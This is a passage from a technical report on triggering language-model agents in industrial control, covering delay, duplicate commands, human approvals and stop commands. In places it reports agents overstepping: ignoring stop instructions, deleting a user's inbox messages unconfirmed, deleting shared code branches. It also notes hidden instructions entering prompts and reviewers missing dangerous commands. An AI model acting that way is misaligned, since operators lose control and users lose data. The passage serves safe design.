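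The network takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Liu and colleagues compared it with eight other triggers by AUC, the chance that a trigger scores an event that needs help higher than one that doesn't. Their network reached 0.738. The best language-model trigger, a small model trained to answer yes or no, reached 0.668 and took 40 milliseconds. Another language-model trigger composed a suggestion first and counted any non-empty answer as a yes. It took almost 4 seconds per event and scored 0.505, barely better than chance. A trigger should therefore determine whether to act before the system composes an action.

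An AUC of 0.738 is still modest. If the scores of both groups of events follow bell curves of equal width, a gate with that AUC can catch 95% of the events that need help only by also firing at 77% of those that don't. At the same catch rate, the best language-model trigger would fire at 85% of the events that don't need help.

The gate also improved the suggestions. Liu and colleagues tested it with 14 language models, and the F1 score rose for every one, by 16.7 points on average. Little of this gain came from timing. Calling the language model at every event, while keeping the list of relevant items, lowered the average score by only 3.2 points. Replacing the list with random items lowered it by 8.6 points. Part of the gain also came from better instructions, because the advantage shrank to 12.7 points against language models that determined when to make suggestions without the gate but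 followed the same style rules.

These results may not transfer to a plant, mainly because faults there are much rarer than desktop events that call for a suggestion. About 24% of the desktop test events required one, compared with one window in 10,000 in the pump example. A gate that fired on 77% of healthy windows would wake the agent about 1,100 times a day. A desktop user can also ignore a poor suggestion and loses little if a good one never comes, whereas a missed fault in a plant can damage equipment. Finally, the F1 scores are based on another AI model's judgments of the suggestions, so they don't measure any physical outcome.

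Desktop events come with named files and pages, and Liu and colleagues derived their training labels from existing examples of helpful suggestions. Engineers could build a similar graph from a plant's sensors, valves and pipes, but they would have few labelled faults for training. Speed would matter less, because a trigger that takes 40 milliseconds is fast enough for a sensor that reports once a second.

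The benefit of selecting the right context is more likely to carry over. Similarly, agents in Joo and Kim's plant used lessons from past incidents when the prompt contained them, but rarely when they had to look them up in the operating journal with a search tool. A message that wakes an agent because the tank is too full should therefore include the valve command, the inlet flow and any recent valve repairs.

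### Worded events on a production line

The laboratory production line in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) relies on subscriptions. The paper explains that raw signals need translating first because the same change can have several meanings. When one bit in a PLC changes from 0 to 1, this may mean "motor on" for the equipment, the start of a transport step for the station, and the start of a delivery for the production planner. Engineers therefore write rules in advance that specify which changes count as events and how to word them for each agent.

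All events go into one log in the order they occur. A manager agent turns a user's request into tasks and adds them to the log. Each operator agent controls one station. In one sample, a sensor detects a workpiece at the start of a conveyor at 12:05:00, and a second later the agent for the storage station runs the conveyor forward for 13 seconds. When another sensor detects the workpiece at a holder, the agent checks that the workpiece may leave the station and runs the conveyor for another 8 seconds.

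For each decision, the agent's prompt lists its role, the station's sensors and actuators, the available commands, the standard procedures and the latest events. The model outputs a short reason followed by one command. Any text that enters the log also enters the prompt, including instructions an attacker has hidden in it.

Xia reports that the line carried out 88% of the plans that language models produced for 50 requests in everyday language. To test responses to events, Xia and colleagues prepared 100 situations, each with a known correct command. Standard procedures covered 68 of them, and the other 32 were unexpected. The table gives the share of correct commands for four models without extra training.

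| Model | All cases | Standard cases | Unexpected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 100% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 65% | 63% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 53% | 3% |

GPT-4o followed written procedures perfectly but chose the wrong command in 19 of the 32 unexpected cases. This weakness is serious because ordinary PLC code can already follow procedures, and unexpected events are the main reason to use a language model. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, did best on the unexpected cases, but 32 cases are too few to rank the models with confidence.

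After further training on examples from the line, GPT-4o answered all 100 cases correctly. However, the paper describes a single dataset for both training and testing. The perfect score shows that the model could learn this line's correct responses, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a fault that the examples don't include. Each test also presented a fixed state of the line, so no conveyor moved while the model worked out its answer. Xia and colleagues consider anything below 100% too unreliable for direct control and suggest that the system propose actions for a supervisor to approve.

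### From a deviation to a tested action

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) adds a test between the model's decision and the equipment. A monitor tracks the plant's operating state and checks that measurements stay within the bounds for that state. When a measurement leaves its bounds, the monitor calls an action agent, which receives the current and desired states and proposes a move, such as a new setpoint. As in the reactor study described earlier, a simulation then tests the move, and a validator accepts it or reports which limit it would break. After a rejection, a reprompting agent puts the reason into a new prompt, and the action agent tries again. If the attempts run out, a cautious fixed policy or a human operator takes over.

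The study tested planning and continuous control separately. The planning test used random finite-state machines, which are maps of operating states and the permitted moves between them. The model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation, with up to five corrections. The abstract gives a total of 180 maps, but the results list 20 maps for each of ten sizes, which would make 200. The largest had 25 states and 300 permitted moves.

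GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, usually at the first attempt and in about 2 to 4 seconds. Llama 3.2, a small model running locally, succeeded on 30% of the largest maps and took 37 seconds on average. It often proposed a route that the validator had already rejected, despite instructions in its prompt not to. A conventional search algorithm would have found the shortest route every time, so the test is more useful for measuring how well a language model follows rules and uses corrections than for justifying its use in route planning.

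The control test used a laboratory rig with two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan throughout. The agent had to hold their average temperature at a setpoint. The researchers compared it with a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which calculates its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

| Controller | Average error on the real rig | Average error in simulation |
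|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama models | Not tested | 1.88 and 2.12 |

The agent's average error was 35% larger than PID's on the real rig and about three times as large in simulation, though Vyas and Mercangöz describe their performance as similar. PID also needed no language model, so to justify its use here, the agent would have to offer something else, such as an explanation or a response to an unfamiliar fault.

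The models also made basic errors in physics. One model divided the power equally between the heaters although one heater was already hotter, and another ignored the heat lost to the room. In one calculation, a model took a single large time step instead of many small ones and overestimated the temperature after 30 seconds by 3.3 degrees. This error is several times the average control error, which is a good reason to leave such predictions to a simulation.

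Neither experiment tested the complete sequence from trigger to fallback. The planning test had no plant to monitor, and the heater agent planned consecutive 30-second intervals. When the attempts ran out, the planning test kept the last route and the heater test applied the best proposal so far, so neither switched to a fallback.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 appeared in 2022 and the others in 2024. Current models are much stronger at planning and physics, so the error rates are probably out of date. But a plant that changes during the calculation is still a problem with any model.

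### When retries help and when they don't

The 2026 study by Vyas and colleagues ran the same loop on two simulated plants, but with a fallback. On a mixing plant with five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals of 60 and 51 seem to include ten runs without a fault.) On a chemical reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The researchers wanted to measure the agents alone, so they counted any run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even if the plant kept operating.

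The reactor's hardest fault for GPT-4o-mini was a cooling valve stuck almost shut. The model found safe setpoints in four of ten runs, all on its first proposal, so retries only used up time. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, typically after about two corrections. The simulation can test a proposal only against faults that engineers have already modelled, so it may approve the wrong action for a new fault.

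Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend limiting retries by how often the same kind of failure recurs, not only by the number of attempts. They also recommend giving the agent feedback that includes the limit violated, by how much, and the equipment involved. For discrete actions, such as opening a valve, a quick check of permitted moves may be enough, so the agent has time for many attempts. Checking a setpoint requires a slower simulation of how the process will respond, which leaves time for only a few attempts.

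The tutorial also describes cases in which a language model is the wrong tool. The agent only adds delay if a table of rules already covers the faults, and it is too slow for a process that needs a response within milliseconds.

### When the plant changes while the model reasons

The two-heater rig shows how delay can lead to more delay. On the real rig, the agent averaged 34 seconds to settle on an action and took up to 73 seconds. In simulation, where the plant paused while the model worked, it averaged 12 seconds. The real heaters stayed on during the calculation, so the temperatures no longer matched the model's predictions. This led to more corrections, which took more time, during which the temperatures changed again.

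A faster model solves only part of this problem. In the reactor study, each call for an action took 2 to 3 seconds, but a complete run took 43 to 52 seconds on average. In the mixing plant, the extra time went to retrieving plant knowledge, running simulations, checking results and repeating steps.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) treats the model as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. The model's reasoning time acts like network delay, because each answer is based on the plant's state when the model received its data. A failed call acts like a lost message and leaves the previous setpoint in force. If an agent runs every ten minutes and takes 34 seconds to answer, the current setpoint can be based on data more than ten and a half minutes old, and one failed call nearly doubles that age.

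Du and Chan outline a stability argument. If the fast controller can tolerate disturbances up to a certain size, and the error in the model's setpoints is also limited, the plant stays near its target. They call this a design template and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Software that restricts setpoints to a permitted range can supply the limit on setpoint error, though the range may have to be narrow.

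Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks open. The incoming water alone would raise the level by 0.8 cm a second, and the pump alone would lower it by 0.3 cm a second, so the level rises by 0.5 cm a second. The agent wakes when the level reaches 5.5 m, 100 seconds before it would reach 6.0 m and trigger the protection system. The agent proposes running the pump for 100 seconds, fast enough to lower the level by 1.3 cm a second if no water were coming in. With the valve still open, the level would fall by 0.5 cm a second, from 5.5 m to 5.0 m.

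If the agent needs 34 seconds, the level has reached 5.67 m by the time the pump speeds up and ends at 5.17 m, which is a harmless error. But if an operator closes a hand valve in the inlet pipe 20 seconds after the trigger, the level peaks at 5.60 m and has fallen to 5.56 m when the agent's command arrives. With no water coming in, 100 seconds of fast pumping lowers it by another 1.3 m, to 4.26 m. The level loop can't correct this because the closed hand valve blocks the inflow.

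A state check just before execution prevents this. Software reads the measurements again and compares them with the plan's predictions for that moment rather than with the original readings, because the level should have risen by 17 cm under the plan. Here the level is 11 cm below the prediction, which might pass, but the inlet flow is zero instead of 0.8 cm a second, so the software discards the command and the agent starts again with new data. The check must therefore cover the conditions the plan depends on as well as the measurement that fired the trigger.

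Each command also needs an expiry time, after which the software discards it. Suppose the level rises another 5 cm during the 10 seconds the pump takes to speed up, and the designer wants to keep the level 10 cm below the trip point. The command must then take effect before the level passes 5.85 m, which gives the agent 70 seconds from the trigger. On the two-heater rig, at least one of the 53 recorded calculations took longer than that. Two calculations of average length would take 68 seconds in total, so there is barely time for a second plan.

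At 70 seconds, the PLC should stop waiting and apply a fixed fallback, such as running the pump at full speed. The PLC needs its own timer because a crashed agent can't report its failure. If the fallback isn't enough, the protection system still acts at 6.0 m.

If the level rose by 0.5 cm a minute instead, the agent would have 70 minutes, and a delay of 34 seconds would hardly matter. Vyas and colleagues write in their tutorial that the process sets the time limit, regardless of the model's speed. They consider delays of tens of seconds acceptable for batch processes and slow supervisory tasks, and leave anything faster to conventional controllers.

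A slow action also needs checking after it starts. The tutorial recommends comparing the plant's actual behavior with the simulation and intervening if they diverge. In the tank, this would detect the problem if an operator closed the hand valve just after the state check, when the pump had already begun to speed up.

### Several events at once

An agent that takes 34 seconds per event can handle about 106 an hour. If 120 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 14 an hour, and each new event waits longer than the last. The agent would need 2.6 hours to handle the 275 alarms from the last minutes at Milford Haven one at a time, which is another reason to group related alarms.

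The order in which the agent handles events also matters. Suppose an operator asks for a cooler tank, the pump's vibration changes and the inlet valve sticks, all within a few seconds. If the agent handles these events in order of arrival, it won't respond to the rising water for more than a minute. With a priority queue, it can deal with the water first. The queue should rank events by how soon they could cause harm and remove those that have already cleared. It also needs to raise the priority of old events gradually, or the agent in a busy plant may never get to less urgent problems such as the pump's worn bearing.

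Running several agents in parallel shortens the queue but can produce conflicting commands. One agent might speed up the pump to lower the level while another slows it down to protect the bearing. If only one agent at a time can control each piece of equipment, they can't override each other, and that agent should receive both events.

### The same event twice

An agent may receive the same event twice because an alarm chatters, a restarted program rereads its log, or a network resends a message whose confirmation was lost. If the agent responds to a high level by increasing the pump's speed by 10 percentage points, a duplicate event brings the total increase to 20 points.

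Giving each event an identification number lets the software recognise copies. Commands should also be safe to repeat. "Set the pump to 70%" has the same effect whether it arrives once or twice, unlike "increase the pump by 10 points". Xia's command to run a conveyor for 13 seconds is not safe to repeat, because a second copy could push the workpiece too far. "Run until the sensor at the holder detects the workpiece" would be safer. A repeatable command still needs an expiry time, because a late copy of "set the pump to 70%" could undo an operator's more recent change.

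A lost connection creates the same problem for commands. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, connected an agent to a machine that deposits thin films. If the connection fails after the agent sends a command, the agent can't tell whether the machine carried it out. After reconnecting, their software repeats only requests to read data. The agent has to check the machine's state before sending another command.

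In the same system, a successful reply confirms only that the control software accepted the command, and any refusal by an interlock appears later in a separate log. One wrongly formatted command to a power supply received a normal reply but was then lost without any record, so the power supply stayed off. An abort command also returned long before the machine was safe, because the shutdown took about 30 seconds. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the equipment's state after every command.

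The state can also be out of date. The machine's list of active alarms kept every alarm until an operator reset it, so an agent reading the list could respond again to a fault that had already ended. Each reading should therefore include the time the sensor took it, and the software should reject readings that are too old.

### The same event, different responses

The reactor study shows how much a language model's responses to one event can vary. GPT-4o-mini found a safe response to the same stuck cooling valve in four of ten runs. An operator could therefore infer little about the next run from one success.

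Settings that make the model's output less random help, but they can't make an agent consistent if its prompt contains changing timestamps, readings and earlier events. It is more reliable to restrict the agent to a short list of permitted commands and check each choice with ordinary code. Two runs may still differ, but both have to stay within the same limits. If one response to a recurring fault works repeatedly, engineers can turn it into a fixed rule and stop calling the model for that fault.

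Changing the model can also alter the responses, and a cloud provider may update a model without notice. The tutorial recommends fixing the model version and recording it with every decision. Before any update, engineers should replay recorded faults and confirm that the new version's actions still pass the validator. Comparing the wording of its answers would be less useful, since differently worded answers can contain the same command.

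### Trials on real equipment in 2026

Many studies of language models in control still test them only in simulation. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) reports that language models tuned controllers successfully in 75% to 89% of cases on one set of 100 simulated processes and in 77% to 79% on another. It notes that these results don't show the models are ready for use in a plant, since the study didn't test noise, actuator limits or real-time delay. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) also lists tests with physical hardware as a necessary next step.

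Two trials from autumn 2026 used real equipment, but neither relied on plant events to wake the agent. Joo and Kim's agents ran on a ten-minute timer, and the agent in the film-deposition trial carried out an assigned task.

Joo and Kim's plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, where several research groups use it daily. A PLC controls the equipment, and the agents could change setpoints only through a separate safety program. This program checked that the setpoint was on the list for that run, that the value was within its range, and that no person had recently changed anything in the plant. It also limited the size and frequency of changes. After writing a value, it read the value back to confirm the change.

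The agents reached the target range in 12 of the 14 live runs. This is encouraging, but with so few runs the long-term success rate could be between about 60% and 96%. The ten-minute timer suits a process that changes slowly, and the trial shows little about how the same agents would handle a sudden fault.

In separate tests on recorded data, Joo and Kim gave four models a detailed description of the plant, including known sensor faults and lessons from past incidents. The models then avoided the most tempting mistake in each task about 20 percentage points more often. One of those lessons was that a status signal can show normal operation while the drying unit is in an abnormal cycle. An agent without that knowledge could wake at the right moment, read the signal and wrongly conclude that the unit was working normally.

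Penkov and colleagues' agent wrote recipes for coating glass with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. The thickness of each pair had to be within 3% of 6.85 nanometres. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 at first and on Claude Fable 5.1 for all the scored coatings. Its first recipe relied on the laboratory's calibration records, but carbon built up 30% faster than the records indicated, so the coatings on two pieces of glass were about 20% too thick. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected the recipe and reduced the error to 2.26%, and then to 0.79%.

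The agent's slowness did no harm here because it wrote each recipe in advance and left the exact timing to the machine's motor controllers. It still had to respond to some events during the runs. Five runs in a row paused at the same pressure step, and each time the agent chose to retry, which worked. But when the control software rejected three uploads because it was set to local control, the agent kept checking for a change, although its instructions required it to stop.

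The researchers recorded 16 defects in the software, its configuration and the surrounding records, and attributed none of them to the agent. One outdated reading from a power supply kept the agent from noticing that the coating process had never started. In another run, an operator forgot to load the glass. The machine completed every step of the recipe without an alarm, and the agent had no sensor that could detect the empty holder.

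## Human-initiated triggers, approvals and stops

The film-coating agent started work because a person gave it a task. People can also approve an action an agent proposes, veto one that will otherwise go ahead, or stop one already under way. All four are often called "human in the loop", but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Act | Example in the tank plant | If the operator is silent | What the operator must know in time |
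|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The operator asks for cooler water | The agent stays idle | That the job is needed, and what the request permits |
| Approve | The agent proposes a faster pump speed and waits | The pump speed stays the same | Why the change is needed and what it will do |
| Veto | The agent will speed up the pump in five minutes unless the operator objects | The pump speeds up | That the countdown is running, and any reason to object |
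| Stop | The operator interrupts while the pump is draining the tank | The pump keeps draining | What the equipment is doing, and what state the stop will leave it in |

An operator who does not respond may agree, be away from the desk or not have seen the message. If the agent must wait for approval, an absent operator blocks every action, including useful ones, whereas an agent that may act unless vetoed can go ahead with every action, including harmful ones. A veto rule therefore suits small changes that are easy to reverse, such as lowering the temperature by one degree, while an approval rule suits changes that are hard to undo, provided that the plant can safely wait.

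In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent's question to a person can include a default answer, which applies if nobody responds within a set time. For example, the tank's agent might ask whether a cleaning job is still going ahead and keep the water at 60 °C if it gets no answer in ten minutes.

### What one request can set off

An operator who starts an agent can give it very little autonomy or a great deal. The instruction "Set the water to 55 °C until 2 p.m., then return it to 60 °C" specifies one setpoint, two values and an end time, so the operator can predict everything the agent will do. "Keep the tank ready for cleaning this week and use as little steam as possible" leaves the agent to find the cleaning times, choose the temperatures and decide how early to start cooling. If the agent reviews its plan every ten minutes, it will make 1,008 decisions in a week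 from that one instruction.

The broad request can also lead the agent to set standing triggers, such as waking whenever the cleaning schedule changes or the steam flow passes a limit. These could fire after the operator who made the request has gone home, and the operator on duty may not know they exist. Each standing trigger therefore needs a named owner and an expiry date, and needs to be visible on the operator's screen.

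A single request to a coding agent can start a large amount of work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users of its Codex agent had made at least one request for work that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, but that the longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

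Vague instructions add to the risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. In both cases, the user started the agent but the agent chose the target. The same could happen in a plant with two tanks if an operator told an agent to "drain the old batch".

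One remedy is to set rules before the work begins. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same 18 simulated actions by a personal assistant, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on another model's review, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

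The standing rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules. For the tank, "ask me before changing the pump speed" would have the same weakness. With "never run the pump above 80%", the person decides in advance, and ordinary code can enforce the limit.

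### When the agent asks for help

Triggers can also work in the other direction, when a condition in the agent's work causes it to ask a person for help. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes an early version of such a trigger for a wheeled robot that followed a planned path. Before setting off, the robot simulated the trip and stored the positions it expected to reach. Each second during the trip, it calculated the probability, under that prediction, of a position at least as extreme as its actual one. A value near 1 meant the trip was going as expected, and a value near 0 meant something surprising had happened.

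When the value fell below a threshold, the robot ran ten new simulations from its current position and reported its confidence in reaching the goal in time. This resembles the gates that trigger language models. The surprise check took 0.003 seconds, and the full assessment took 46 seconds on average.

Over 20 runs per condition on the real robot, the surprise value averaged 0.91 when the simulation included the sandbags on the path, 0.60 when it left them out, and 0.26 when a box unexpectedly blocked the way. In simulated tests, a more sensitive threshold made the confidence reports more accurate but required more computing time.

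There is much less evidence about people. Conlon and colleagues recruited no participants, and the first author acted as the supervisor in ten demonstration runs. When a box blocked the path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor drove it around the box, and the robot then finished the trip on its own. These runs show that the handover can work for someone who knows the system well. The robot could also stand still during its 46-second assessment, whereas the level in a tank filling at 0.5 cm a second would rise by 23 cm in that time.

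Language-model agents have no such simple measure of surprise. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for asking about them. With all the facts, four leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. With facts missing or obscured, and the models left to judge when to ask, they solved only 4% to 24%.

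The scoring makes the drop look especially steep, because an agent had to find every gap to pass. On the database tasks, the best model found 61% of the gaps. If it found each gap independently, its chance of finding all four in a typical task would be about 14% in a single attempt and 36% in at least one of three attempts. Its actual pass rate was 39%. Even so, an agent that overlooks two gaps in five is a poor judge of when an operator needs to step in. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, so newer models may do better.

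How sure an agent should be before it acts alone depends on two costs, which *Act or Escalate?* (2026) identifies as the cost of a wrong action, c_w, and the cost of a person's time, c_l. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w. It should therefore ask when:

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a wrong pump command costs 50 times as much as a human review, the agent should request review whenever it estimates its chance of being right at less than 98%. But *Act or Escalate?* found that language models estimate their own accuracy poorly and that models differ widely in when they request review. An agent that estimates 99% but is right only 90% of the time would act without review, at an expected cost equal to five reviews.

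Approval rules are safer when they include conditions that don't depend on the agent's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a person when the probability of success is too low, but also whenever an action is irreversible or exceeds a spending limit. Ordinary code can check the last two conditions. Similarly, in Claude Code, a person has to take over approvals if the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the program ends. In a plant, ending the program could leave a valve half open, so the same rule would need a fallback controller.

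Several agents may also need answers from the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that could search for a missing fact, ask for it or continue with other parts of their task. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, because it can keep working until the person answers. The best question for the person to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took this into account had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. In the model, however, the person always answers correctly.

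### How well people check

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. The operators then have to watch a process that rarely fails and take over when it does. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation has removed the daily practice that would prepare them for it.

Manual skill fades without use. An operator who hasn't adjusted the tank's inlet valve by hand for months may open it too far, then close it too far, and make the level swing. The operator will then find it hard to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator whom an agent calls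 in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Operators cannot be relied on to watch a system continuously. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. The paper draws on earlier studies and industrial examples and reports no experiment of its own, but its argument applies more strongly to agents, because an agent that handles both routine and unusual faults leaves the operator with even less practice. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator.

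People tend to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as approval requests accumulate.

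Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct recent evidence on how often people refuse dangerous approval requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

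The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, but a survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect engineers in a real plant to take more care. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven kinds of action, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some of its actions without a close look.

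Approval rates from everyday use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be appropriate if nearly all the requests are harmless. They are more selective about larger decisions, and reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may come from fatigue. They also distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If an operator rejects a pump speed of 90%, the agent needs to know whether to try 80% or leave the pump alone.

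The wording of an approval request affects how well anyone can judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had shown a command without its effect. In a plant, "Write 550 to register 12" would have the same flaw. An operator could check a request worded as "Lower the tank from 60 °C to 55 °C, which will take about 40 minutes".

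Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new ones. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. Monitoring may work well for software, which people can test and often restore. In a plant, where an agent might need correcting once a month, Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention is a serious obstacle to it.

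### The operator's hour

Even a perfectly attentive operator has only 60 minutes in an hour. Approvals fit only if:

requests per hour × minutes per review ≤ minutes available

Joo and Kim's agent could change a setpoint every ten minutes, and an agent like that may make six requests an hour. If each request takes three minutes to check properly, six would take 18 minutes of every hour.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Minutes of review needed |
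|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 72 |

Reviewing the requests that four agents make in an hour would take one operator more than an hour. If alarms and other duties leave the operator 20 minutes for reviews, a single agent's requests take up almost all of that time. With four agents, the operator would have 50 seconds per request and would probably approve nearly everything quickly. Approvals that look careless are therefore partly the result of the decision to assign so many agents to one operator.

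Waiting times become a problem before reviews take up the operator's whole hour. If requests arrive at random and an operator with no other duties spends exactly three minutes on each, the average wait for a review to begin is 1.5 minutes at ten requests an hour and 13.5 minutes at 18. The fast leak through the stuck inlet valve allowed only 70 seconds for a response, so even an immediate three-minute review would be too slow.

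Approving a range instead of each change saves most of this time. The operator might permit any temperature between 55 °C and 60 °C until the end of an eight-hour shift, with no more than one degree of change every ten minutes. A single ten-minute review would then replace up to 48 three-minute reviews, which would have taken 144 minutes in total. Code can enforce the range, and the agent needs to request approval only to go outside it.

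### Whether approvals are worth their cost

The best argument for human starts and approvals is that people know things the sensors don't measure. An operator may know that a maintenance crew is working on the outlet pipe, or that a customer has cancelled the order the agent is working on. Approval also gives a person the chance to prevent an irreversible mistake. Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review properly. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking six actions an hour would need approval about once every 21 hours. The share could be much higher in a plant, where actions such as mixing two chemicals can't be undone.

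Critics reply that approvals are too slow for urgent actions and become routine for the rest. Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells the alternative, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Its data are still strong evidence that adding a hurried person achieves little. Of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer let through, the testers refused only 6, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

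The automatic reviewer also makes mistakes. It let through 11% of the dangerous commands, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, and in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A plant has good reason to require human review of rare, slow and irreversible changes, and to enforce fixed limits on all other changes, whoever approves them.

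### Making a stop command work

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. A typed "stop" is only another message that the agent has to read and interpret. In a plant, the agent might also not read it until the model finishes its current answer.

Stopping the agent also differs from stopping the process. In the earlier example of the inlet valve stuck open, the agent runs the pump fast for 100 seconds to lower the level from 5.5 m to 5.0 m. Suppose the operator orders a stop after 50 seconds, when the level is 5.25 m.

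- If this shuts down only the agent, which was supposed to slow the pump again later, the pump keeps running fast and empties the tank in about 17 minutes.
- If it stops only the pump, the water rises by 0.8 cm a second and reaches the safety trip at 6.0 m in 94 seconds.
- If the operator had let the agent finish and the pump had returned to normal speed, the water would have taken 250 seconds to reach the trip.

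Stopping halfway can thus be worse than finishing. A stop command needs a safe state, which the designers choose in advance, and a safe order of steps for reaching it. For the tank, a separate valve should first shut off the incoming water, then the steam valve should close, and then the pump should stop. The level then stays constant and the water slowly cools, which gives the operator time to build the picture of the plant that Bainbridge considered necessary.

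Some processes have no such resting state. Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft in flight, which must be stabilised because it can't shut down. Bainbridge considered a manual shutdown usable only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that a process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

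The stop command also needs a path that bypasses the agent. A physical button can signal the PLC or the protection system directly, so it works even if the agent has crashed or misunderstood the situation. The PLC should then reject new commands from the agent, discard pending ones, and move the equipment to the safe state. It must also disable the agent's standing triggers, or the next high-level event could start the agent again. Only a person should be able to switch the agent back on.

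Operators benefit from a separate control that disconnects the agent but leaves the process running. If the agent is only making poor choices about steam, the ordinary temperature loop can hold the water at a preset temperature without losing the batch. For a full stop, the screen should confirm success from measured flows and valve positions, since an abort command can return before the equipment is safe, as it did on the film-coating machine. Neither control helps if the operator sees no reason to use it, which can happen when a valve reading is false, as at Milford Haven.

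## Triggers set off by faulty or falsified data

A trigger can follow its rule exactly and still fire at the wrong moment, or fail to fire, because its input is wrong. Better limits and longer timers reduce spurious firings from random noise, but they don't help when the data show a shut valve as open. Different kinds of wrong input need different defences.

| Wrong input | Example in the tank plant | Result |
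|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | The level sensor sticks at 5.0 m while the tank fills | The high-level trigger never fires |
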